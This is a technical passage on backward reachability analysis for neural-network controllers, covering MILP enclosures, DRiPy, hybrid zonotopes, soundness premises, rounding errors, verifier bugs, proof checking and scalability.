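In the one-dimensional example, the grid points are −2, 0 and 2, with lower values 3, −1 and 3 and upper values 4, 0 and 4. Let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be the weights on the three points. The MILP constraints are

- x = −2λ₁ + 2λ₃
- λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1, with no negative weights
- 3λ₁ − λ₂ + 3λ₃ ≤ y ≤ 4λ₁ + 4λ₃
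- λ₁ ≤ b₁, λ₂ ≤ b₁ + b₂ and λ₃ ≤ b₂
- b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1, where b₁ and b₂ are 0 or 1

Setting b₁ = 1 forces λ₃ = 0 and selects the interval [−2, 0], while b₂ = 1 selects [0, 2]. If b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 were allowed, the solver could put half the weight on −2 and half on 2, giving y = 4 at x = 0.

For functions of several variables, the method starts with OVERT's one-variable bounds, extends them to a common grid and combines them. To add two functions, it adds their lower values and, separately, their upper values at each grid point. To subtract g from f, it subtracts g's upper value from f's lower value, and g's lower value from f's upper value.

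Multiplication and division need more care because a product of two linear functions is not linear. The method finds the range of each factor over a whole grid cell and applies interval arithmetic. At each grid point, it then keeps the loosest result from the cells that share that point. For division, the divisor's enclosure must exclude 0.

This is safe but can be very loose. Suppose that v lies in [1, 2] and c in [0, 1] throughout a cell. Interval arithmetic then bounds vc only by 0 and 2, even at v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, where the product is 0.75. Akinwande and colleagues tighten such products with the McCormick envelope, four linear inequalities that follow from the limits on v and c:

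- vc ≥ c
- vc ≥ 2c + v − 2
- vc ≤ c + v − 1
- vc ≤ 2c

At v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, they limit the product to between 0.5 and 1.

The number of simplices grows quickly with the number of variables. For a function of six variables, two intervals per coordinate give 64 cells and as many as 46,080 simplices. Using one 0–1 variable for each simplex is impractical. Numbering the simplices in binary reduces the number of 0–1 variables to 16, but this encoding has seven continuous weights per simplex, or 322,560 in total. The simpler encoding needs only 729 weights because neighbouring simplices share them.

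Akinwande and colleagues designed these enclosures for forward analysis. In September 2026, *Closing the Loop* described them as the basis of the best solvers that treat the verification of nonlinear systems as a combinatorial problem.

### The backward query with a disturbance

In *FABRIC*, Akinwande and colleagues use polyhedral enclosures for backward analysis. They write the dynamics as

x⁺ = x + δ(F(x) + π(x) + w)

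where δ is the length of a time step and w is a disturbance from a known set W. The network has one output per state variable, fixed at 0 for those it does not control directly. The query for the lower limit on coordinate xᵢ is

minimise xᵢ subject to

- x ∈ D and x⁺ ∈ T
- x⁺ = x + δ(y + u + w)
- (x, yₖ) lies in the enclosure of Fₖ, for every coordinate k
- u = π(x), in the MILP encoding of the network
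- w ∈ W

The MILP optimizes over the disturbance and the state together, so the resulting box contains the whole may set. If W is a box, the disturbance adds one continuous variable per coordinate and no 0–1 variables, so the MILP grows only slightly.

Suppose the example becomes x⁺ = x² + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. The may set is [−√2.1, −√0.9], or about [−1.449, −0.949]. With the two-piece bounds on x², the query returns [−1.55, −0.45], compared with [−1.5, −0.5] without the disturbance.

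An enclosure affects the query much as a disturbance does, because y can take any value between the bounds. In the example, y has a range of width 1 at each state and w has a range of width 0.2, so the enclosure loosens the result far more than the disturbance does. Shrinking the domain reduces the enclosure's error but does not change W.

The query requires a control that is added to the dynamics, so it does not directly cover the nonlinear ground robot above, whose next position depends on the cosine of a network output. The unicycle benchmark in *FABRIC* avoids this problem by including heading and speed in the state, which the network changes.

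### Refinement with DRiPy

*FABRIC* applies domain refinement to this query in an algorithm called DRiPy:

1. Encode the network over the current domain D.
2. Build the polyhedral enclosures of the dynamics over D.
3. Minimise and maximise each coordinate to obtain a box.
4. Make this box the new domain and return to step 1.

The algorithm stops when the ratio of the old domain's volume to the new one's, minus 1, falls below a threshold α, or after K rounds. DRiPy needs no limits on the control because it starts from D rather than from the any-control set.

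Without step 2, the enclosures would stay the same, and the next round of refinement would return the same box. The MILP already gives the smallest box around all the states its constraints allow, so adding this box as a constraint would exclude none of them.

New enclosures are tighter because the same number of pieces now covers a smaller region. For x², the gap between the secant and the tangent at the midpoint is h²/4 on a piece of width h, so halving the domain cuts the gap to a quarter. Encoding the network again doesn't make an exact solution more accurate, but it tightens the bounds on the neurons and can remove 0–1 variables. In the example, the neuron is always off after the first round.

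With two equal pieces in each round and no disturbance, the calculation goes as follows:

| Round | Domain | Gap between the bounds on x² | New box | Old length ÷ new length − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2] | 1 | [−1.5, −0.5] | 3 |
| 2 | [−1.5, −0.5] | 0.0625 | [−1.425, −1] | 1.35 |
| 3 | [−1.425, −1] | 0.0113 | [−1.418, −1] | 0.018 |
| 4 | [−1.418, −1] | 0.0109 | [−1.418, −1] | 0 |

With α = 0.01, the algorithm stops after the fourth round, and its lower limit is within 0.004 of the exact value, −√2. With K = 2, it would stop at [−1.425, −1]. Both results are valid outer bounds.

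### DRiPy against HyBReach-MILP

Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP on three systems. TORA, a cart with an actuator, has four state variables, and its only nonlinear term is 0.1 times a sine. The unicycle, a simple car model, also has four state variables. The attitude benchmark uses six to describe the orientation and rotation of an aircraft.

For each system, the researchers trained controllers with 0.5, 1 or 2 times as many neurons as the controller in an established competition. The TORA controllers had three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons each, and the attitude controllers had three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 each. The unicycle controllers had a single hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons.

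Every test went five steps back, with all five steps in the same MILP. Each solver call could take up to 900 seconds, and DRiPy used α = 0.01 and at most 10 rounds. The table gives the volume of the outer box and the computing time for one controller from each system:

| System and controller | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, medium | 0.139 in 1.1 s | 0.157 in 2.6 s | 0.041 in 5.2 s |
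| Unicycle, medium | 1,700 in 4,981 s | 151 in 55 s | 42 in 125 s |
| Attitude, small | 373,000 in 1,872 s | 25,700 in 78 s | 125 in 1,166 s |

All methods handled TORA without difficulty. HyBReach-MILP was the fastest and gave a tighter box than DRiPy did without refinement, as expected, because it treats the dynamics more precisely. With refinement, DRiPy's box was 3.4 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's.

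The much larger differences on the other two systems are partly due to HyBReach-MILP often reaching the time limit, which loosened its certified bounds. On the attitude benchmark, HyBReach-MILP also used a coarser OVERT setting because it otherwise timed out. The factor of almost 3,000 between the two attitude boxes therefore reflects what each method achieved under these limits, and HyBReach-MILP's result could be tighter if the solver finished.

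Comparing DRiPy with and without refinement largely avoids this problem. Refinement made the box about 3.6 times smaller for the medium unicycle controller and about 200 times smaller on the attitude benchmark. Running times varied widely and did not increase consistently with network size. The medium unicycle controller took only 125 seconds because refinement converged in fewer rounds, whereas the small and large ones took 1,898 and 1,611 seconds. On the attitude benchmark, the largest controller was the fastest, at 627 seconds.

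The attitude domain has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's box has 63% of that volume, so it excludes little. DRiPy's refined box has 0.02% of that volume but is still about 290,000 times as large as the benchmark's avoid set. The paper does not estimate the exact backward set, so it is unclear how much of the refined box is excess.

The unicycle benchmark is also inconsistent, because its published domain limits the speed to between −1 and 1 but the initial states have speeds of about 1.5. A bound over that domain does not cover those initial states. To use it in a safety proof, an analyst would have to enlarge the domain and rerun the computation, which could change both the volumes and the times.

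### Hybrid zonotopes for nonlinear systems

For linear dynamics and ReLU controllers, Zhang and colleagues represented the exact backward reachable set as a hybrid zonotope. But hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they generally give only an outer bound when the dynamics are nonlinear.

*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) encloses the set of all triples (x, u, p(x, u)) in a hybrid zonotope. It then combines this enclosure with the hybrid zonotope that exactly represents the pairs (x, π(x)), and keeps the triples whose p(x, u) lies in the target. As in the linear case, a closed formula gives the result.

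They compare two ways to enclose a nonlinear function of one variable. One uses OVERT's separate upper and lower bounds. The other, called SOS after the special ordered sets used in optimisation, takes one piecewise-linear approximation and adds the same error margin everywhere. For N breakpoints, the sizes are:

| Enclosure | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equalities |
|---|---|---|---|
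| SOS | 2N + 2 | N − 1 | N + 4 |
| OVERT | 4N − 4 | N − 1 | 2N |

With 10 breakpoints, SOS uses 22 continuous generators and 14 equalities, while OVERT uses 36 continuous generators and 20 equalities. OVERT is usually tighter because its error bound varies along the curve, whereas SOS applies the largest error everywhere. Both use nine binary generators, so they add the same number of binary variables to later MILPs.

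The test system was a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force includes a cubic term:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂⁺ = 0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3u

The controller had two hidden layers of 10 and 5 ReLU neurons, and the target was a square of side 0.1. Zhang and colleagues enclosed x₁³ using 10 breakpoints and computed backward reachable sets for up to eight steps. OVERT gave tighter sets than SOS.

Their refinement procedure puts a box around the states and controls in the last outer bound, encloses the dynamics again over this box and recomputes the set. Only coordinates that appear in a nonlinear term need new limits. Here only x₁ does, so each refinement requires two MILPs per time step. The network's hybrid zonotope stays the same because it is already exact. The procedure uses the box only to construct the new enclosure, so the final set can still have gaps.

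For the set five steps back, the error settled after one refinement. Zhang and colleagues measure this error as the excess volume divided by the volume of the outer bound, so it cannot exceed 1 and is not comparable with measures that divide by the volume of the exact set. Each further refinement added about the same computing time, because the number of generators did not grow.

The same approach works for controllers with tanh neurons, but the network then needs an enclosure too. In a test with two layers of 5 tanh neurons and 7 breakpoints per neuron, refinements after the first brought no further improvement.

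These experiments have two state variables and at most 15 neurons, much smaller than those in *FABRIC*. *FABRIC* compares its outer bounds only with HyBReach-MILP, so it is unclear whether hybrid zonotopes would be practical for the unicycle or attitude systems. The MILP that checks a hybrid zonotope against the initial states would need 0–1 variables for the dynamics as well as the network.

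## What the guarantee says and what it depends on

An outer bound P on the backward reachable set comes with a single guarantee:

if x is in D but not in P, then f(x) is not in T

In the scalar example, P = [−1, 1] and T = [−1, −0.5]. A system at 1.5 is outside P, so it can't land in T at the next step. It lands at −1.5. A system inside P doesn't necessarily reach T, since one that starts at 0 never enters it.

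The argument for the guarantee has six premises:

1. The present state is in D.
2. If the method uses control limits, they contain every output of the network on D.
3. Each relaxation holds throughout the region where the method uses it.
4. Every side of P comes from a certified bound and not from the best solution found.
5. If the method splits a region, the cells cover all of it.
6. The arithmetic is exact.

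If any of these is false, P may omit a dangerous state, and the error may not be visible in the output. An invalid bound is often smaller than a valid one, so it can look like an improvement.

### Soundness, completeness and empty results

A method is sound if every bound it certifies contains the backward reachable set. It is complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any state in a given region enters T.

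The LPs built from affine bounds are sound but incomplete. For T = [−3, −2.5] they returned [−3, −1.5], so they cannot show that the state −2 is safe, although it is. A MILP that encodes every ReLU exactly is complete when the dynamics are linear. It is no longer complete when the dynamics are nonlinear, because the enclosure of the dynamics includes next states that the system never reaches.

Many tools combine the two kinds of method. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN usually starts with a gradient search for a counterexample, then runs one pass of bound propagation, which is sound but incomplete, and then uses branch and bound. Incompleteness leads to false alarms and wasted computation, but unsoundness invalidates the safety argument.

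If the solver proves that the backward query, or a relaxation of it, has no solution, then no state in D can reach T in one step. If the solver times out before finding any solution, such a state may still exist.

An empty result is worth checking because a mistake in the constraints, such as a wrong sign, can also make them contradictory. One quick test is to simulate one step from a few states, place a small target around each resulting state, and confirm that the solver finds a solution for each target.

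### The domain and the control limits

When the target set T is [−3, −2.5], the state 2.7 moves in one step to −2.7, which is in T, but 2.7 lies outside D = [−3, 2]. A correct bound over D can omit this state because the bound covers only states in D.

Rober and colleagues assume that D contains all possible previous states. They enforce the state limits by clipping inside the dynamics for nonlinear systems, but not for linear ones, because clipping would make the dynamics nonlinear. Akinwande and colleagues define D as the region where they expect the system to remain. The backward computation can't check either assumption. An engineer can support either one with a forward analysis showing that the system stays inside D, or add a monitor that treats every state outside D as dangerous.

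Any method that starts from the any-control set can miss dangerous states if the network's outputs exceed the control limits.

Ignoring saturation can also cause a method to miss a collision, even if it doesn't use the any-control set. Suppose the double integrator's network outputs −1.6 at position 3.9 and velocity 1.2. Without clipping, the model predicts a velocity of −0.4, which is outside the obstacle [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25]. An actuator that stops at −1 takes the system to position 4.6 and velocity 0.2, which is inside the obstacle.

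The two extra ReLU layers described earlier fix both problems if the real input saturates at the same limits. Alternatively, the analyst can use a verifier to bound the network's output over D and take that certified range as the control limits. Akinwande and colleagues note that tight limits are often hard to obtain. They set the limits for their HyBReach-MILP runs by a parameter search, which still leaves the analyst to prove that the network's output stays within them.

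### Relaxations and cells

Over the region [−1, 1], CROWN's bounds on the scalar controller are −(x + 1) ≤ u ≤ −2x, so the next state lies between −1 and −x. Suppose a program stores these bounds and reuses them over all of D for the target [−2, −1.25]. The stored bounds exclude every next state below −1, so the LPs have no solution and the program reports an empty set. But the state 1.5 moves to −1.5, which is inside the target.

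To prevent this, a program can store each relaxation with its region and recompute it whenever the new region isn't contained in the old one. The program can also run the network on random states in the region and check that each output lies between the bounds. An output outside the bounds reveals an error, but sampling can't prove that there are no errors. Ladner and colleagues list a verifier in the 2026 competition, called ACT, that compares sampled runs with computed bounds in this way.

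Splitting D into cells can fail if the cells leave a small gap. Three equal cells covering [−3, 2] are each 5/3 wide. If a program rounds the width down to 1.66, the last cell ends at 1.98 instead of 2. For the target [−2, −1.99], the states from 1.99 to 2 are dangerous, but no cell contains them. A program can avoid such gaps by computing each boundary once, using it for both neighbouring cells, and setting the outermost boundaries to the limits of D.

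If the solver times out on a cell, that cell must stay in the result, at its full size if necessary. The program may discard a cell if it has proved that no state in the cell enters T. It may also skip calculations that cannot change the result. For example, Rober and colleagues skip an LP when the side of the cell it would tighten already lies within the box found so far, because solving it could not enlarge the box.

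### Certified bounds after a timeout

Suppose the analyst runs the two MILPs for the scalar example, and both reach the time limit with these values:

| | Lower limit on x | Upper limit on x |
|---|---|---|
| best state found | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| certified bound | −1.4 | 1.5 |
| true optimum | −1 | 1 |

The certified bounds give the box [−1.4, 1.5], which is loose but valid. The best states found give [−0.75, 0.75], which omits half of the backward reachable set. Initial states in [0.8, 0.9] lie outside this smaller box, so the analyst would declare them safe even though they all enter T at the next step.

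The best solution and the certified bound can differ even when the solver reports an optimal solution, because MILP solvers normally stop once the two agree to within a set tolerance. With a relative tolerance of 0.01%, a coordinate near 1,000 taken from the best solution could be off by 0.1. Using the certified bound instead takes no extra computation.

### Rounding and solver tolerances

Computers store most real numbers only approximately. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and the computer rounds the result of almost every operation. Near 100 million, these numbers are 8 apart, so adding 0.75 to 100 million gives 100 million.

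Suppose the last layer of the scalar controller adds 10⁸, 0.75, −10⁸ and −0.75 in that order, and then adds −2·ReLU(x). The four constants cancel in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the 0.75 is lost in the first addition, so the constants sum to −0.75. At x = 0, the exact controller applies 0 and the system stays where it is, but the 32-bit controller applies −0.75 and the system lands in T. If the processor adds 10⁸ and −10⁸ first, there is no error. The same weights can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on the order in which a machine adds the terms, and a verifier that uses exact arithmetic would not detect this.

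Researchers have exploited rounding errors to make neural network verifiers give wrong results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs on which a trained network violates a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to return wrong results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* describes adversarial networks whose actual robustness differs from the computed value because of rounding. These are deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often an ordinary controller would cause a wrong result.

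For ordinary weights, the rounding errors are usually small. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a sum of k products is off by at most about k × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For six products whose absolute values add up to 10, that is about 4 millionths. Later layers can amplify the error, so a rigorous estimate has to account for them.

Solvers also work to a tolerance, and many accept a point that violates a constraint by around a millionth. Admitting a few extra states is harmless for an outer bound. But the solver also computes its certified bound with rounded numbers, so the bound may be slightly too tight, or the solver may report that a feasible problem is infeasible.

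Tolerances can make two contradictory results look correct. In the scalar example, no state with x ≥ 1.00005 enters T. But if a checker accepts next states up to 0.0001 outside T, then x = 1.00005 counts as a counterexample to that claim. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules of the 2026 verification competition for this reason. A counterexample must now satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output satisfies the constraints only to within 0.0001, the tool that reported it gets full points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a tool that returned "unsat". The organisers compute the output in one fixed software environment so that the decision is reproducible. They acknowledge that this computation is also rounded, so it cannot settle the most borderline cases.

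### Rounding in the safe direction

One way to handle rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes the interval [0.333, 0.334]. This outward rounding makes the bounds slightly looser but keeps the exact value inside them.

A solver doesn't need to do all its work this way. Suppose an LP minimises c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, with x in a box. For any multipliers λ ≥ 0, every solution satisfies

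c·x ≥ (c + Aᵀλ)·x − λ·b ≥ (the minimum of (c + Aᵀλ)·x over the box) − λ·b

INVPROP uses the same Lagrangian argument. The solver can find λ in ordinary arithmetic, since an inaccurate λ only loosens the bound. The program needs outward rounding only for the last expression, which takes a few sums and products. For a MILP, the program has to repeat this in every branch that remains at the end of the search and keep the loosest result.

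By itself, outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's calculation but not in the controller's. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verification system must model both, either accurately or conservatively. A conservative model allows the control input to be anywhere within a proven error bound ρ of π(x), and the backward query treats that error like a disturbance. In the example with the four constants, ρ would have to be at least 0.75, which would reveal the problem.

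### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error. In the 2023 competition, Marabou marked every property in a set of vision transformer tests as proved, and no other entrant found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that the results were unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, cite this case as a reason to test verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained 26 classifiers and planted 206 counterexamples in them. One part of the training made each network misclassify the chosen inputs by a small margin, and the other made it resist attacks everywhere else, so that the usual searches would miss the planted inputs. Any verifier that claims to prove a property that has a planted counterexample has a bug. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT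 and Marabou.

The team behind α,β-CROWN then proposed a version for the annual competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in that version has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports "unsat" probably has a bug. These tests can reveal that a verifier is unsound but can't prove that it is sound. They also use classifiers, so they don't test the code that adds a system's dynamics or a target set.

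An analyst can run a similar test on a backward bound by simulating many states in D and looking for one outside P that lands in T. A stronger check is to have a second verifier prove that no state in D outside the finished box enters T. In n dimensions, 2n slabs, one beyond each side of the box, cover this region, and the verifier has to check each of them. This can catch an invalid relaxation, a missing cell or a misused solver value, whatever method produced the box. The second verifier should build its constraints separately from the first tool, or both may make the same mistake.

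### Proofs that a smaller program can check

Proving the verifier correct is rarely practical. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library that would be close to infeasible to verify directly. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof of each result, which a much simpler program called a proof checker can then check.

For linear constraints, the proof is a list of multipliers. To prove that g·x ≤ β whenever Ax ≤ b, the verifier supplies a vector λ, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the three conditions that a checker tests:

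λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β

These are enough, because g·x = λᵀAx ≤ λᵀb ≤ β.

In the scalar example, let z = ReLU(x). Every state that enters T satisfies x − z ≤ 0, because a ReLU's output is never less than its input, and −x + 2z ≤ 1, because the next state is at least −1. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives x ≤ 1, which is the upper bound of the box. Anyone can check this proof by hand using the multipliers 2 and 1.

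To prove that a query has no solution, the multipliers must satisfy λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0, so that the weighted constraints add up to a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Adding the constraint −x ≤ −1.1 to the sum above gives 0 ≤ −0.1, so no state x ≥ 1.1 enters T.

Some proofs need a case split. Take T = [−3, −2.5] and the claim that no state in [−2.4, 2] enters it:

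- If the neuron is off, the next state is x, so x ≤ −2.5. This contradicts x ≥ −2.4.
- If the neuron is on, the next state is −x, so x ≥ 2.5. This contradicts x ≤ 2.

The complete proof is a tree with one split and a vector of multipliers at each of its two leaves. As *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains, the checker goes through the tree, confirms that every split is correct, and verifies the contradiction at each leaf. It therefore checks that the cases cover every possibility, as well as checking the bounds.

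A checker that used rounded numbers could introduce errors of its own. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic, so there is no need to trust the solver that found them.

Marabou can produce such proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker for these proofs is part of Marabou. The user therefore relies on the checker being correct. Functional programming languages let developers write a precise checker and formally prove it correct, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that this approach led to the first certified checker for neural network verification.

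The main obstacle is proof size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. This matters less for a controller with 10 neurons than for an image classifier. Zhou and colleagues add that each proof-producing system works only with its own verifier, so it cannot test most other tools.

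A checked proof also covers only the constraints that the verifier received. If the analyst enters the wrong mass for the vehicle, the proof will be correct for a vehicle with that mass but may not hold for the real one.

### Model errors, sensors and the time between steps

Suppose the actuator in the scalar example delivers only 90% of the commanded input. At x = 1.2, the model predicts a next state of −1.2, which is outside T. The real input is −2.16 instead of −2.4, so the system moves to −0.96, which is inside T. The real system therefore reaches T from a state outside P = [−1, 1], even though all six premises can hold.

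A safety margin can cover such errors if the analyst knows how large they may be. If the real next state differs from f(x) by at most e in each coordinate, the analyst can extend every side of T by e and compute P for the larger target. Whenever the real next state is in T, f(x) is in the larger target, so x is in P. Here the inputs reach −4 on D, so the error can be as large as 0.4. The larger target is [−1.4, −0.1], and the smallest interval around its backward reachable set is [−1.4, 1.4], which contains 1.2.

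The same margin can account for the controller's rounding errors, although it is only as reliable as the value of e. Experiments can show that a proposed value is wrong but cannot prove that it holds for every state.

Sensor errors need separate treatment because the controller acts on the measured state. Suppose the true state is 1.1 and the sensor reads 0.95. The controller applies −1.9, and the system lands at −0.8, which is inside T, although 1.1 is outside P. To cover such cases, the analyst can replace π(x) in the query with π(x + r), where r is a sensor error that the solver can set to any value within its limits. If the error is at most 0.15, the set of dangerous states becomes [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.2, 1.3]. An operator who compares the measured state with this set must widen it by another 0.15 on each side, because that measurement also has sensor error.

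Finally, the guarantee covers only the times at which the model computes a state. For example, if the ground robot moves in a straight line from (−1.2, 0.7) to (−0.7, 1.2) during one step, both endpoints are outside the obstacle [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], but the robot cuts through the obstacle's corner between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds into the step.

Enlarging the obstacle also solves this problem. The robot moves at most 1 unit per step in each coordinate, so every point on its path is within 0.5 of the nearer endpoint in each coordinate. If both endpoints are outside [−1.5, 1.5] × [−1.5, 1.5], the path cannot touch the real obstacle. The analyst computes P for this larger square and requires the robot to start outside both P and the square. For a system that accelerates or turns during a step, the analyst must derive the margin from a bound on its continuous motion, which the discrete model doesn't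 include.

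## What one step costs, and what happens over many steps

Every exact query requires deciding whether any state in D with c·x ≤ b enters the target set T. In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear. Schilling and Zimmermann note in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that Sälzer and Lange later repaired parts of the proof, mainly how it represents real numbers.

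A "yes" answer is easy to confirm, because anyone who knows the right on/off pattern of the neurons can find a dangerous state with one LP. But the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are easy to confirm. A program that solved it quickly for every network could be used to solve all of those problems quickly too, and most computer scientists believe no such program exists.

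A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. Give each logical variable its own state coordinate between 0 and 1, and let a network add up two kinds of terms:

- xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each coordinate, which is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between
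- ReLU(c − a − b) for the clause above, which is 1 if c is true and a and b are false, and 0 for every other assignment

No term is negative, so the sum is 0 exactly when the state is an assignment that satisfies every clause. If the next state has this sum as one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and T contains only the point 0, then the backward reachable set is empty exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, and one hidden layer is enough for this construction.

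### What this means for a small controller

NP-completeness describes how the worst cases grow, and the construction above needs one state coordinate for every logical variable, so a controller with few inputs is much easier to handle. In the double integrator's controller, the five first-layer neurons switch on or off across five lines in the plane. Five lines cut the plane into at most 16 regions, so the first layer has at most 16 on/off patterns. Within each region, the inputs to the second layer are affine in the state, so its five neurons cut the region into at most 16 pieces. The whole network therefore has at most 256 patterns instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a computer can solve one LP per pattern in a few seconds.

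A query with many neurons isn't necessarily slow, since only undecided neurons need a 0–1 variable. The largest controller for TORA, the cart with an actuator, has 600 neurons. A MILP covering five steps could therefore need up to 3,000 of these variables for the network, yet DRiPy finished in 6.7 seconds. DRiPy took 627 seconds with the largest attitude controller, which has 384 neurons but controls a system with six state variables and more strongly nonlinear dynamics.

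The theorem means that an analyst cannot expect a useful limit on verification time that holds for all controllers of a given size, so the certified bound a solver returns after a timeout is very important. The theorem doesn't show that any particular controller is hard to verify.

### Counting the queries

A box in n dimensions takes 2n queries. If the analyst splits the region into r cells and goes back τ steps, Rober and colleagues' algorithms solve up to 2nrτ LPs. This bound grows linearly with n if r is fixed, but a uniform grid with k cells per coordinate has r = kⁿ.

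Dividing each of the quadrotor's six coordinates into five intervals gives a grid of 15,625 cells, so one step takes 187,500 LPs and 15,625 runs of CROWN. Kotha and colleagues ran this computation in 662 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds per cell. A system with twelve state variables, each also divided into five intervals, would have 244 million cells and need 5.9 billion LPs. This would take about four months even if the time per cell stayed the same. Guided partitioning with its limit of 750 cells needs at most 9,000 LPs for the quadrotor.

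MILP methods solve far fewer problems, but each one can take much longer. For the attitude benchmark, DRiPy solves 12 MILPs per round. It runs at most 10 rounds and allows up to 900 seconds per MILP, so the worst case is 120 MILPs and 30 hours of solver time. The actual runs took 10 to 20 minutes.

Inner bounds usually take longer because each proposed box needs its own forward verification. On the same benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to compute an inner bound with CRISP and about five hours with SHARP.

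### Faces, corners and layers

Splitting isn't the only source of growth. Suppose *DRIP* runs k rounds of refinement per step. It starts from a box with 2n faces, and each round adds at most one face for every face of the target. If the target is a box, the outer bound after one step has at most 2n(1 + k) faces. This polytope is the target for the next step, so each round there can add 2n(1 + k) more. After t steps, the limit is

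2n(1 + k + k² + … + kᵗ)

For the double integrator with five rounds, the limits for the first five steps are 24, 124, 624, 3,124 and 15,624 faces. Many of these faces are redundant in practice, and the five-step computation took only about 0.3 seconds.

The number of corners is a bigger problem in higher dimensions. A polygon has as many corners as sides. In six dimensions, a box has 64 corners, but a polytope with 72 faces, the most possible after one step with five rounds, can have 54,672. *DRIP* feeds CROWN one input per corner, and CROWN's computing time grows with the cube of the layer width.

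Everett and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. One is to use DRIP-HPoly, which never computes the corners. The other is to use LPs to replace each polytope with a slightly larger one that has a fixed number of faces. They found the replacement unnecessary for the systems they tested, but those had only two state variables.

INVPROP's computing time grows with the square of the network's depth. To tighten the limits of the neurons in each layer, it carries the target back from the output through every layer, so one sweep with m hidden layers takes about m² layer computations. Kotha and colleagues contrast this with forward verification, whose time grows linearly, but that linear growth applies to a single pass that leaves the inner limits unchanged. When CROWN computes all the limits itself, it also takes quadratic time, but it does so once, while INVPROP repeats the sweep for every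 gradient step and every round.

The quadrotor's closed-loop network has 70 hidden neurons, so each round of INVPROP optimises up to 140 limits. Kotha and colleagues recommend boxes for systems with many state variables, because approximating a rounder shape would take far more half-spaces. They also warn that their method of splitting the domain may not scale to high dimensions.

### The systems handled so far

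The table lists some of the largest closed-loop systems for which researchers have computed backward bounds, along with a few smaller ones for comparison.

| Work and system | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, ground robot | 2 | 10, 10 | linear |
| Zhang, Zhang and Xu, ground robot (exact set) | 4 | 10, 5 | linear |
| Rober and colleagues, quadrotor | 6 | 20, 20 | linear |
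| Kotha and colleagues, quadrotor | 6 | 20, 20 | linear |
| Rober and colleagues, ground robot | 2 | 10, 10, 10 | nonlinear |
| Akinwande and colleagues, TORA | 4 | up to 200, 200, 200 | nonlinear |
| Akinwande and colleagues, unicycle | 4 | up to 1,000 | nonlinear |
| Akinwande and colleagues, attitude | 6 | up to 128, 128, 128 | nonlinear |
| Albool and Shoukry, HalfCheetah | 17 | 128, with Bernstein activations | linear approximation along recorded runs |

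The controllers have grown from a few dozen neurons to 1,000, but none of the ReLU systems has more than six state variables. The number of state variables appears to be the tighter limit. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with it, and the number of corners and the number of simplices in a polyhedral enclosure also grow with it.

### Using one bound as the next target

A vehicle moving fast may already be unable to avoid a collision one step before it happens, so engineers usually want to look further back. The simplest way is to use P₁, the outer bound for the original target T, as the target of a new one-step computation. The result, P₂, contains every state that enters T in exactly two steps, provided the state after the first step is still in the domain D. If x is such a state, its next state f(x) enters T in one step, so f(x) lies in P₁ and x therefore lies in P₂. A system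 that leaves D for one step and then returns could reach T without appearing in either bound.

To prove that a system avoids T for τ steps, the analyst checks that the initial states are outside T and outside all the bounds P₁ to P_τ.

The bounds become looser as the chain grows. In the scalar example, f(f(x)) = −|x| = f(x), so the exact two-step set is again [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1], with length 1. But the chain uses the one-step box [−1, 1] as the target for the second step, and the states that enter this box in one step are exactly the states in [−1, 1], with length 2. Even an exact method cannot recover the gap (−0.5, 0.5) in the second step, because the target already includes it.

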